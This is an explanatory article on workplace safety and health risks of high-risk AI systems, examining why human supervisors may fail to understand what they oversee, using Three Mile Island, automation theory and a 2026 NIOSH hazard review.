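# Safety and health risks of high-risk AI at work, and why human supervisors may not understand what they oversee

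## Workplace risk, high-risk AI and the job of the human supervisor

Occupational safety and health (OSH) is the prevention of injury, illness and mental harm caused by work. Employers now use AI systems to steer vehicles, guard machines, read medical scans and assign shifts, so a system that fails or is misused can injure people at work or make them ill. A common safeguard is to have a person supervise the system. How well this protects people depends partly on whether the supervisor understands the system and partly on how the work of supervising affects them.

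Take a warehouse where driverless trucks carry pallets between the racks. A worker sits in a side room in front of a map of the vehicles, a few camera views and a stop button, with instructions to watch the trucks and press stop if something goes wrong. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 according to the robot maker ABB, uses the word "supervisor" for this person. The word also fits a doctor who checks an AI system's reading of a scan, or a clerk who approves what a software agent has drafted. In general, a supervisor is anyone whose job is to watch an AI system, judge its output and override or stop it. (A worker's boss is a line manager, which is a different job.)

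The worker in the side room has to know a lot to press the button at the right time. They have to tell whether truck 7 is slowing because it has detected a person or because a sensor is dirty, and whether its detour around the loading bay is sensible. They also need to know how far a full truck rolls after the stop command, and whether trucks that ran well all summer will still run well in November, when the floor is wet and low sun comes through the open doors. This knowledge helps only if the worker has it in time to stop the truck.

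### Hazard, risk and the rank of a watching human

A hazard is a possible source of harm. *Hazard and Risk*, a guide from the Irish Health and Safety Authority, gives the standard example of water on a floor, which is a slipping hazard for anyone who walks through the room. A barrier across the doorway lowers the risk because hardly anyone can then slip on the water, but the hazard remains because the water is still there.

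Ireland's HSA and the Canadian Centre for Occupational Health and Safety (CCOHS, *Hazard and Risk*) define risk as the likelihood of harm to a person exposed to a hazard, though both also consider severity when they grade risks. Steimers and Schneider (2022), of the German accident insurers' research institute, use the definition from engineering standards in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, which is the probability of harm combined with its severity. This definition suits AI better, since a system that fails once in a million runs may still be intolerable if the failure kills someone. Exposure covers how much, how often and by what route a person comes into contact with the hazard. In the HSA's guide, a single exposure to airborne asbestos is high risk because it may lead to fatal lung disease, while a short spell at a display screen is very low risk.

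Steimers and Schneider divide workplace risk into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. The worker with the stop button affects only the last of these. The trucks are as heavy as before, and people still walk the aisles. Suppose the trucks produce 100 dangerous moments a year with someone in the way, and the supervisor stops the truck in time in 95 of them, so five people are hit. If the supervisor is a little more tired the next year and stops it in time in 90, that still sounds good, but the number of people hit doubles to ten.

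Safety professionals have a ranking for this, the hierarchy of controls. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, has five levels, with the most effective at the top:

1. Elimination: change the process so that no truck has to run there at all.
2. Substitution: use a lighter, slower vehicle.
3. Engineering controls: put up a fence, or fit a sensor that cuts the drive when something is in the path.
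4. Administrative controls: train people, mark walking routes, schedule rest breaks.
5. Personal protective equipment: issue safety boots and helmets.

The CDC orders the levels this way because the top three work without much human involvement, while the bottom two take continuous effort from workers and their line managers. Human supervision of a machine belongs at the fourth level. The stop button is hardware, but it protects people only if someone notices each danger, interprets it correctly and presses the button in time.

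The Machinery Regulation follows the same logic. Manufacturers must first design hazards out, then add protective measures, and only then inform users about any remaining risk. An emergency stop must back up other safeguards, not replace them. For driverless machines like the warehouse trucks, the supervisor's controls may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position. The machine may run only while the supervisory link is active, but its own control system must carry out the safety functions by itself, even while the supervisor is sending commands, so that safety does not depend on the supervisor.

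Sometimes a small change in the task removes the need for vigilance. Steimers and Schneider give the example of a robot arm that must never grab a human. It is hard for a learned system to recognise humans in every posture and outfit. If the designers instead allow the arm to grip only a fixed set of workpieces, they get the same protection from a much easier recognition task, because they can describe each workpiece completely.

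Human supervision can be useful even though it ranks low in the hierarchy of controls. Physical barriers can't prevent a wrong diagnosis, and the CDC accepts that administrative controls can reduce exposure, particularly while an employer is still putting better ones in place. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard against the risks that remain after technical measures. But they also collect evidence that overseers miss errors and sometimes add new ones, and Steimers and Schneider warn that a human in the loop does not automatically lower the risk and may raise it by reacting slowly or misreading the situation. It therefore seems right to treat the supervisor like any other protective measure and expect an employer who relies on one to show how often that person catches the failures they are there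 to catch.

### Which systems count as high-risk

Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, a system can become high-risk by two routes. It may serve a safety function in a product, meaning one whose failure would immediately increase the risk of injury, such as the software that detects a person and halts a truck. Or an organisation may use it in a sensitive area listed in the law, such as managing workers. This area includes hiring, and the compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes the question of whether the developer, the recruiter or somebody else is responsible for oversight. Article 14, which *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) reprints, makes effective human oversight a design requirement for both kinds of system. If the truck's software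 fails, it may run someone over, while a bad shift planner harms workers over months through pace, hours and loss of control.

### What a supervisor may fail to understand

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a search for signals. The relevant information has to be available, and the supervisor has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The supervisor then needs the authority, the skill and a workable way to intervene. Learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data, cause problems at each of these steps.

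The supervisor's most basic question is what the system is doing now. In conventional software, an engineer writes the rules, and another engineer can trace a decision back to the code that produced it. Developers of a learned system don't write its rules. They supply examples and a training procedure, which adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs fit the examples. Steimers and Schneider write that the specification exists only implicitly, in the data, and that people usually find the decisions of a deep neural network almost impossible to explain. The trained models they have in mind always give the same output for the same input, so randomness is not the cause. The models have no design rationale to read, so a supervisor who sees truck 7 slow down has to guess why.

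On-screen explanations may help less than they seem to. Steimers and Schneider point out that a system can give a clear, coherent account of its decision that is inaccurate or incomplete, and Gaube and colleagues conclude from the research that neither explanations nor transparency guarantees real understanding. Specialists can also struggle to understand these systems. In its summary of a commentary on workplace AI, the CDC cautions that a design risk can stay hidden until an employer uses the system, and that even then an unexpected fault may be hard to trace to its source in the algorithm. The CDC has some hope for research that extracts readable features from inside language models, but a worker with two seconds to decide needs something much simpler.

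A supervisor who knows what the truck is doing still needs evidence from outside the system to judge whether the truck is doing the right thing. The supervisor needs this evidence most when inputs are unlike the training data, because learned systems are weakest there. Steimers and Schneider give the example of a model that learned to recognise people from social-network photos. It may not recognise workers in protective gear, because nobody in the photos was wearing any.

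Tests of road cars show that this worry is not just theoretical. AAA, the American motorists' association, tested automatic braking for pedestrians at night. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, the systems avoided no collisions in 2019 and 60 percent in 2025, but the high-visibility clothing that roadside crews wear had effects ranging from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Smith (2025), in *High-Visibility Clothes Are 'Invisible' to Autobrake Systems, Says IIHS*, describes night tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which cars repeatedly hit dummies in reflective clothing. These tests used cars in the dark, not warehouse trucks, but most supervisors would assume that a colleague in a bright reflective vest is the easiest thing in the building for a machine to detect, and would relax at the wrong moment.

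A confidence score does not reliably fix this. A classifier in effect draws a border between "person" and "not a person", and an input's distance from that border can serve as a measure of certainty. Steimers and Schneider note that this measure is meaningful only where the training data were plentiful. Where data were sparse, the border is based on few examples, so an unfamiliar input can land far from it and receive a high but uninformative score.

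Nobody can test a learned system in every situation that a busy workplace will produce, so the supervisor has to judge how it will behave in untested conditions. A good track record may not be a reliable guide, because performance can change even when the model does not. In data drift, the inputs change, for example because a technician replaces a sensor with a slightly different type or the light changes with the season. In concept drift, the inputs look the same but the correct answer has changed. Steimers and Schneider describe a model that uses distance measurements to work out the minimum safe distance between a machine and its operator. If someone later increases the machine's speed without updating the model, the measurements look the same as before, but the distance that used to be safe is now too short. Systems that keep learning while in use can also move away from their original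 specification and are difficult to validate.

The person at the button can't easily notice any of this. If the trucks went from failing to detect one pedestrian in a thousand to one in three hundred, the worker in the side room would probably see nothing unusual that week. Gaube and colleagues observe that some signals appear only in aggregate. They therefore distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers follow performance across many cases and retrain or redesign the system.

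### The supervisor as a worker at risk

An employer who lists the supervisor as a protective measure in a risk assessment can easily overlook that the supervisor is also a worker, and that a job's design alone can cause harm. OSH specialists use the term "psychosocial hazard" for any aspect of how employers design or manage work, such as excessive pace or lack of control, that can cause mental or physical harm. According to Human Resources Online, the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, estimates that psychosocial risks, including high demands with limited control, lead to the loss of nearly 45 million years of healthy life annually. UN News (2026) reports that the agency expects AI, among other changes, to intensify such problems or create new ones if employers do not address them.

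Robert Karasek's demand-control model, from 1979, is among the most widely used accounts of how this kind of harm arises. Demands are the pace and amount of work and conflicts between roles. *The Cross-Sectional Association of Scales from the Job Content Questionnaire 2* divides control into skill discretion, the chance to use and develop one's abilities, and decision authority, the worker's say over the work. A job is "active" when demands and control are both high, and "passive" when both are low. Low demands with high control produce little strain. High demands with low control are the harmful combination, because the worker faces pressure without the means to manage it.

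The evidence for the model is decent but inconsistent. *The demands–control–support work stress model and risk of ischemic heart disease* pools 21 studies and finds a raised risk of heart disease with job strain, though only 22 percent of the individual estimates were statistically significant and there was some sign of publication bias. Researchers also measure strain in different ways, according to a review of 496 studies cited in *Chronic Occupational Stress and Immune–Inflammatory Dysregulation*. For mental health, control may matter more than demands. In *Development of a European job exposure matrix (EuroJEM) for psychosocial exposures*, which draws on Finnish, Norwegian and Swedish registers, diagnosed depression was 1.28 times as frequent in occupations where low decision authority was most likely as in those where it was least likely, after adjustment for age and education. The ratio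 for high demands was 1.08, which is statistically compatible with no effect. Depression was less common in active jobs than in low-strain ones. The study estimated exposure for occupations rather than individuals, so other features of those occupations may explain part of the difference.

Supervising an AI system can fall in different parts of this scheme, depending on how the work is arranged. A worker who oversees twenty trucks and gets a steady stream of alarms faces high demands, and has little control if they can only stop or restart the trucks. Overseeing one truck that almost never errs is a passive job, in which the worker sits still for hours and has a small chance of having to answer for a catastrophe. Gaube and colleagues warn about oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it, and about productivity targets that reward accepting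 the system's output quickly.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence of what the work feels like. The researchers gave four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the system was weak and concentrate on borderline cases, and they asked for a clear role and a meaningful part in the work. These were short workshops about exam marking, and the researchers did not measure health, so the findings show a plausible source of strain but do not establish that it causes illness.

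The Machinery Regulation's limits on the supervisor's commands make sense for the people in the aisles, but they leave the supervisor with very little of what Karasek calls decision authority. An employer can compensate, for example by giving supervisors a say over breaks, rotation and how many machines they watch. The regulation also requires manufacturers to avoid a work pace set by the machine and monitoring that involves lengthy concentration.

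Harm to the supervisor also weakens the protection of everyone else. Faas and colleagues adopt an account by Sterz and colleagues in which effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough knowledge, command of one's own faculties and the motivation to do the job properly. Fatigue and monotony weaken the last two. Supervisors can also lose knowledge. EU-OSHA's *Cognitive Automation*, a brief from the EU's workplace safety agency, lists deskilling among the risks of automating mental work. A supervisor who no longer practises a task gradually becomes less able to tell when the system has done it badly. An employer who saves money by giving the worker in the side room a second fleet to watch therefore raises the risk for both that worker and the people in the aisles.

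## Three Mile Island: how trained operators misread a complex plant

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, partly melted while licensed operators were at its controls. The plant had no AI, but the operators' job was close to that of the worker in the side room because they supervised automatic systems that ran much of the plant. They had training, written procedures and the authority to act, but they still misread the plant for more than two hours.

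### The accident

The reactor heated water under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. Pumps sent the water through steam generators, where it passed its heat to a second circuit that drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, with water at the bottom and a cushion of steam on top, kept the pressure steady, and a relief valve above it could let steam out. The reactor vessel had no water-level gauge. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the vessel was always full in normal running, so a gauge seemed unnecessary. Staff assumed that if the pressurizer had enough water, the core did too.

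Just after 4 a.m., with the plant at 97 percent power, the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped. Automatic systems shut down the turbine within two seconds and the nuclear chain reaction after eight. Meanwhile the pressure rose and the relief valve opened, as designed. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape.

The control panel had a light for this valve. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed.

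About two minutes in, the pressure had fallen so far that two large emergency pumps started automatically and pushed roughly 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute into the reactor. That was the right response to a leak. But the operators could see the pressurizer filling up, and they had been trained to keep the system from "going solid", or filling completely with water, because the pressure is hard to control without the steam cushion. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, an operator, Edward Frederick, switched one off and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

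The falling pressure soon caused the pressurizer to fill for another reason. Water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the gauge the operators trusted rose while the reactor was losing water.

More than 100 alarms sounded in the early stages of the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The President's Commission also found that some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, that several instruments went off scale, and that the printer logging the alarms fell behind events and at one point jammed. Craig Faust, the other operator at the panel, later testified that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

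The crew had clues to the leak. Under one procedure, a temperature of 200°F (93°C) in the pipe below the relief valve indicated that the valve was open, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F (141°C). The crew knew this pipe usually ran hot because of a small leak, and the shift supervisor attributed the reading to leftover heat. At 4:11 a.m. an alarm signalled water in the sump of the reactor building. Around 5:00 the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with water. The operators feared the shaking would damage the pumps, and by 5:41 they had switched off all four.

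At 6:22 the crew closed a backup valve and stopped the leak, 2 hours and 22 minutes after it began. Accounts conflict on why they closed it. Frederick testified at one point that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, and at another that the crew could think of nothing else to try. Almost another hour passed before they turned the emergency pumps back up.

The President's Commission estimated that the metal casing had failed on around 90 percent of the fuel rods. Despite this damage, the NRC reports no detectable health effects on workers or the public. It estimates that the two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

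The inquiry also found that if the crew had left the emergency pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open. An automatic safety function was working correctly, and the people supervising it turned it down. This makes the Machinery Regulation's narrow limits on what a supervisor may command seem sensible, but limits that strict would also have had a drawback here, because closing the backup valve was a manual intervention too.

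### Being at the controls without knowing the situation

Mica Endsley, an American engineer, divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant signals, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The crew at Three Mile Island missed some signals. Valves on both emergency supply lines to the steam generators were closed, and for eight minutes nobody noticed the two lights that showed this. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights. The closed valves added to the confusion but did not significantly affect the outcome.

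The more serious failures came at the other two levels. The crew saw the hot pipe and found a harmless explanation for it. They saw the pressure fall while the water level rose, a combination that the plant's head of technical support later said he had never seen. They also projected that the system would fill with water, and they acted to prevent it.

*Humanwashing* (2026), which criticises the loop as a metaphor for decision systems, distinguishes a loop of information from a loop of control. Endsley and Kiris mainly meant the first when they wrote in 1995 about people who perform badly "out of the loop", whereas engineers often mean the second. Frederick and Faust were in the control loop all morning. They could operate every valve and pump they needed, but they had lost track of the state of the plant. An employer who calls someone "in the loop" because they have a stop button has shown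 only that the person has control.

*A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines what degrades situation awareness in nuclear control rooms. It uses a statistical model of 11 factors that affect performance, built from 212 reports of operating events between 2007 and 2021. In the model, training quality and stress were the main drivers. This fits Three Mile Island, but event reports describe occasions when something went wrong, so they can't show how often equally stressed and poorly trained crews got through a shift without trouble.

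### Bainbridge: the tasks that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted the irony that designers who think people are unreliable try to remove them from the system, but still leave them the tasks the designers can't work out how to automate. Operators are usually left to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for rare events over long periods, and skills fade without use, so operators may be least ready when they need to step in.

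Bainbridge adds that someone who controls a process by hand keeps a running picture of it in their head, made up of predictions and decisions as well as readings. This picture takes time to build, so some operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift began. A person who has only been monitoring has to act without it. Frederick cut the cooling water less than five minutes into the accident.

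Bainbridge's most serious objection is that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, using more information and working faster, the person can't verify those decisions as they happen. They can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls this kind of checking an impossible task. At Three Mile Island, the automatic decision to pump in water was correct, but it looked unacceptable to trained operators.

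More instruction does not necessarily help. Procedures can't cover every possibility, so operators have to fill the gaps. Bainbridge finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that training, procedures and design can make a problem worse, just as automation can. At Three Mile Island, the rule against "going solid" (letting the pressurizer fill with water) made sense in normal operation, but during the accident it led the crew to deprive the reactor of cooling water. The emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve also left out the fact that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed the backup valve.

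The job can also harm the person who does it. Bainbridge ranks it among the worst kinds of job because it is very boring and carries great responsibility, yet gives the operator no chance to acquire or keep the abilities it requires. She cites a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues in which operators of controllable processes with coherent information tended to have low stress and good health. Fast processes, and frequent actions that operators could not carry out directly at the interface, were associated with high stress and poor health. These are only correlations, though they agree with later research on job control. Bainbridge also knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

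### Ashby: enough responses, and a way to choose between them

In 1956 W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control systems, published a limit that applies to any controller, human or mechanical. Suppose a plant can suffer *D* different disturbances, the operator has *R* different responses, and under any single response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then the number of distinct outcomes can't be smaller than *D* divided by *R*. With 12 disturbances and 4 responses, at least 3 outcomes are possible, however well the operator chooses. To keep the plant in one good state whatever the disturbance, the operator needs 12 responses.

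The crew at Three Mile Island could have closed the backup valve and left the pumps running, so the number of responses available to them doesn't explain the accident very well. They had trouble telling the disturbances apart. The same light appeared whether the valve was closed or stuck open, so an operator who relied on it would respond the same way in both cases. Giving supervisors more controls is of little use if their display shows different faults as the same thing.

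Designers can get around Ashby's limit by finding one response that suits many disturbances. For example, stopping a warehouse truck makes it fairly safe whatever went wrong. Stopping a reactor's chain reaction offers less protection. At Three Mile Island it stopped after eight seconds, but radioactive decay still produced about 6 percent of the earlier heat, which caused the damage. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she recommends a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thinks they should not build the process. An AI system that controls a power grid or a patient's ventilator is more like the reactor than the truck, so a stop button on it offers much less protection.

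### Perrow: accidents as a property of the plant

Charles Perrow, an organisational theorist who wrote a paper for the official inquiry, did not think that trying harder would be enough to prevent such accidents. In *Normal accident at three Mile Island* (1981) and a book three years later, he argued that some systems produce accidents because of how they are built. His later summary, *Accidents, Normal*, bases this argument on two properties. A system is interactively complex when its parts affect each other in unplanned ways, for example through shared connections and feedback loops, and when operators get their information indirectly. It is tightly coupled when steps can't wait, their order is fixed and substitutes are few, so a failure spreads before anyone can interrupt it.

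An assembly line is neither complex nor tightly coupled in this sense. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone else can take the class when a teacher falls ill. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island, any one of which the operators could easily have handled on its own. He also argues that an organisation can hardly meet the demands of both properties, because tight coupling calls for fast decisions from the centre, while complexity calls for decisions by people close enough to see what is happening. He recommends abandoning, scaling back or redesigning the most dangerous systems, which corresponds to the top of the hierarchy of controls.

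Perrow's theory is hard to test because it predicts that an accident will happen eventually, and no run of safe years can refute that. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) reports an objection by Shrivastava and colleagues that an inevitable accident hardly matters if the expected wait for it is far longer than the system's working life. Perrow concedes that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* were not the kind of accident his theory describes, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes in all of them.

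Three Mile Island may not fit the theory well either. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The water level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps. There was no serious harm, because the reactor was at only 9 percent power and someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. According to the President's Commission, an engineer at the manufacturer warned in a memo that the same event at full power could well uncover the core. An engineer at another power company analysed the misleading water level, and an official at the regulator pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. None of these warnings reached the power companies. *Accidents, Normal* says the designers had not conceived of steam sending misleading information, but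 at least one engineer had analysed that pattern of readings more than a year before the accident.

On this evidence, a good part of the failure lay in how the industry passed on what it knew, which an organisation can improve. High-reliability researchers make a similar general case, based on complex organisations that have had few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. According to Williams and Yampolskiy's summary, these organisations put safety first, build in redundancy and train continually, often in simulators. The high-reliability answer to Perrow's dilemma is to let people on the spot decide while everyone shares the same goals.

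Perrow replies with work by Scott Sagan, who used both theories to examine accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system and found the high-reliability account inadequate. Good organisations can also decay. Scott Snook uses the term "practical drift" for the way daily practice slowly moves away from written procedure. The hot pipe looks like an example. A procedure told operators to close the backup valve once the pipe reached 130°F (54°C), but the shift supervisor had seen about 198°F in the logs and remembered readings just over 200°F. By the night of the accident, the crew no longer saw a hot pipe as much of a warning.

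### Control rooms since 1979, and the arrival of AI

The industry's later changes also count against Perrow's pessimism. The NRC lists new rules for operator training and staffing, better instruments and controls, stronger automatic shutdown and a system for sharing operating experience, and it considers American reactors significantly safer as a result. US plants also adopted emergency procedures based on symptoms, so the crew can respond to a loss of core cooling without first identifying its cause. In Ashby's terms, one response now covers many disturbances. Operators practise these procedures on full-scale simulators.

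The regulator is partly assessing its own work here, and few experiments use real crews. The NEA's *Halden Human Technology Organisation (HTO) Project*, an international research programme with its own control-room simulator, included one licensed crew in its studies in 2022 and seven in 2023.

Researchers are now testing whether AI can help with overload in the control room. In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) had 41 participants work through three increasingly complex scenarios, one group with AI-based decision support and the other without it. The researchers recorded heart rate, temperature, skin conductance and pupil diameter. After adjustment for each person's baseline, pupils were smaller in the group with AI support (p = 0.0029), which the researchers read as lower mental load. This result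 would remain significant after a correction for testing four measures. The other three measures also pointed towards less stress, but their results were not statistically significant.

An earlier paper with several of the same authors, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), describes this kind of support in more detail. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues simulated a formaldehyde plant in which the AI detected a deviation and recommended a procedure with specific values. Across 47 participants, they report lower perceived workload and better situation awareness with the system. They also describe another team's experiment, in which 32 graduate students used a support system to identify the right procedure for nuclear plant faults and made 25 percent fewer errors.

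These results are encouraging for the operators' health, since overload is one way this work harms people, but their implications for safety are less clear. A smaller pupil suggests that someone is making less effort, which could mean that the AI has sorted the alarms well or that the person has stopped checking it. To tell these apart, researchers would have to give participants some wrong recommendations and count how many they caught. *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves a similar uncertainty. It compared degrees of automation in a simulated steam-generator task and found the best combined results with high automation and with a design that relies on the operator's consent, which protects people only if the operator would sometimes refuse.

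### Which remedies carry over to AI

The lesson of the valve light applies fully to a supervisor's screen, which should show the measured state of the machine and not the last command. The warehouse truck's screen should show "stationary" based on a reading from the wheels, because showing "stop command sent" would repeat the mistake of 1979. Alarms should also be ranked, and automatic systems should fail obviously, as Bainbridge demands. She warns that automation can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until nobody can control it.

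On-screen explanations need more caution. Williams and Yampolskiy note that two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island gave conflicting readings, which added to the confusion. They argue that an AI system that reports only that it has malfunctioned is easier to fix than one that gives a misleading reason, but they see value in explanations whose errors are rare or limited. In one experiment they describe, a simulated household robot explained its failures with about 90 percent accuracy, which helped inexperienced users correct those failures.

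Simulator training carries over only in part. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general problem-solving strategies. This applies even more to learned systems. Williams and Yampolskiy cite work by Uesato and colleagues in which deliberately chosen disturbances exposed failures that random testing would almost never have found. A supervisor trained on the faults found in testing may never have practised for the one that occurs in operation.

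The two technologies may differ most in how well people can investigate an accident. By luck, the manufacturer had left a data recorder at Three Mile Island after the plant's start-up, and it preserved much of what investigators needed. They could not reconstruct everything. In 1979, experts' estimates of how much fuel might have liquefied ranged from none to a few tons. Workers did not lift the lid of the reactor vessel until 1984, and according to Perrow's later account, over half the core melted. But engineers could trace the misleading light to its design. They knew why it had misled the crew, which other plants might share the defect and what kind of sensor would fix it.

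Engineers can easily record the inputs and outputs of a learned system, and can often replay them to reproduce an error. But the replay may not show why the error happened, and without knowing that, they can't tell which other situations would produce it or whether retraining has removed it. An employer who restarts such a machine after an accident would do well to add protection that works whatever the cause, such as a fence or a lower speed.

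## The 2026 NIOSH review: which hazards are known and how to assess them

An employer about to install an AI system needs a list of hazards to work out what could go wrong before anyone gets hurt. Researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) and several partner organisations published one in November 2026. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards* (Schulte, Kander and colleagues, 2026) reports a scoping review, which maps what people have written on a subject without pooling the results or giving better studies more weight.

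The team searched eight databases for material published between 2010 and August 2025 and found 25,925 records. They screened 20,205 titles and abstracts, read 622 items in full and kept 216. They deliberately kept the inclusion criteria loose, so letters, websites and blogs could qualify as well as experiments. Of the sources kept, 89 are primary research and 81 are reviews or other secondary work. Most of the rest are professional reports and media pieces.

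Reviewers sorted the sources into 14 categories of hazard:

| Hazard category | Sources | Of which primary research |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss and reduced economic mobility | 120 | 40 |
| Stress, fatigue and work intensification | 99 | 52 |
| Loss of autonomy and voice | 93 | 33 |
| Weaker trust and engagement between worker and employer | 68 | 28 |
| Worsening of existing inequalities in safety and health | 67 | 14 |
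| Inappropriate monitoring, management and selection | 60 | 14 |
| Dependence on AI and loss of skills | 35 | 9 |
| Dehumanisation | 28 | 7 |
| Threats to sense of self and identity | 27 | 13 |
| Physical trauma | 27 | 11 |
| Loss of human connection at work | 22 | 6 |
| Cyberattacks and bullying | 18 | 12 |
| Underpaid, precarious and hidden work | 16 | 4 |
| Harm from cognitive or physical augmentation | 13 | 2 |

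### Reading the counts

The counts in this table measure only how much people have written about each hazard, so Schulte and colleagues warn against reading them as a ranking of dangers. Job loss is at the top and physical injury well down, but economists, psychologists and journalists all write about jobs, while few of them write about physical hazards such as forklifts. The sources that named a workforce mostly named office workers, which probably also lowers the count for physical trauma. A source can count in several rows, and the 216 sources appear 693 times in the table, or about three times each.

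The first author drew up the categories before the review began, from searches in Google and Google Scholar, and refined them with the co-authors. The team reports that the review gave them no reason to add, drop or change a category, although reviewers filed 31 sources under "other". This is weaker evidence for the categories than it seems, because they came from this literature in the first place and the literature was therefore likely to support them.

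The quality ratings don't help much either. Reviewers judged only 29 of the 693 entries unsupported, but their test was whether a source's conclusions followed from its text, references and logic, so a carefully argued essay with no data could pass.

Most of the primary studies are cross-sectional, meaning they measure AI use and health at a single point in time. If workers who use AI report more stress, the AI may have caused it, or employers may have brought AI into departments that were already overloaded. Schulte and colleagues call all 14 hazards "potential" for this reason. They also treated "hazard" and "risk" as synonyms when sorting the literature, so their table does not distinguish a source of harm from the chance that it hurts someone.

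The team excluded material that dealt only with benefits, so the review can't show whether AI makes work safer or more dangerous overall. One potential benefit identified by EU-OSHA is using AI-based worker management to detect dangerous situations and prevent accidents. The review also has little on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, because hardly anyone had studied their effects on workers when the literature search ended.

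For employers, the biggest gap is in protective measures. Fewer than half of the sources proposed any control, and almost none of the proposed controls had been tested empirically. The review is most useful as a checklist. Someone assessing a forklift will think of collisions, but might forget that an attacker could take control of it or that the people working around it could lose skills they will need when it breaks down.

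### Do accidents rise with AI?

In discussing physical trauma, Schulte and colleagues cite two statistics that look like direct evidence of injury. One is a correlation of 0.717 between AI adoption by businesses and workplace accident rates across EU countries in 2021. The other is a finding that workers under AI-based supervision had higher odds of reporting accidents.

The correlation comes from *Conflict Management in Organizations Adopting Artificial Intelligence* (Verdes, Mironescu and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses figures for 27 countries from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, to compare the share of enterprises with at least 10 employees that used AI with the number of accidents per 100,000 workers that caused at least four days' absence. Its results table labels 0.717 a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, but the paper's data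 give a Pearson correlation of about 0.68. The 0.717 is Spearman's rank correlation, the method described in the text, which measures how similarly the two lists rank the countries. The association is strong on either measure.

The accident figures are a bigger problem. Romania, where 1.4 percent of enterprises used AI, has a rate of 36 serious accidents per 100,000 workers. Denmark, with 23.9 percent, has 3,053. Taken literally, Danish workers were about 85 times as likely to have a serious accident as Romanian ones. It is much more plausible that many accidents in Romania are never recorded. Verdes and colleagues acknowledge that reporting differs between countries. If countries with thorough reporting also tend to be richer and quicker to adopt new technology, AI use would correlate with accident rates even if AI had never injured anyone. Fatal accidents would make a better test because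 they are harder to leave out of the records.

The size of the supposed effect is also implausible. Suppose that Danish firms without AI had accidents at the average rate for the 27 countries, 1,084 per 100,000, and that AI explained all of Denmark's excess. If firms with and without AI employed the same number of people on average, the firms with AI would need a rate of about 9,300, more than eight times that of the firms without it. AI users are probably larger than average, which would lower this figure, but many of them won't have used AI near dangerous machines. The Eurostat measure records only whether a firm uses AI, so it doesn't distinguish software that sorts invoices from software that steers a truck.

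Verdes and colleagues note that industry mix could also explain the correlation, because AI may be more common in sectors that were already dangerous, such as construction or logistics. They say the correlation does not establish causation. The NIOSH review repeats the number without these caveats.

The finding on supervision is better supported because it compares individual workers. *Relación entre determinados usos de la inteligencia artificial y los riesgos psicosociales* (Castiblanque and Pizzi, 2024) used a 2022 survey of 27,252 people in Europe. Where employers used AI to monitor or control individual performance, the odds of reporting accidents or injuries were 1.7 times as high (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 1.8). If 10 percent of unmonitored workers reported an accident or injury, this odds ratio would mean that about 16 percent of monitored workers did (odds of 17 to 90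 instead of 10 to 90), an increase of about 60 percent rather than 70.

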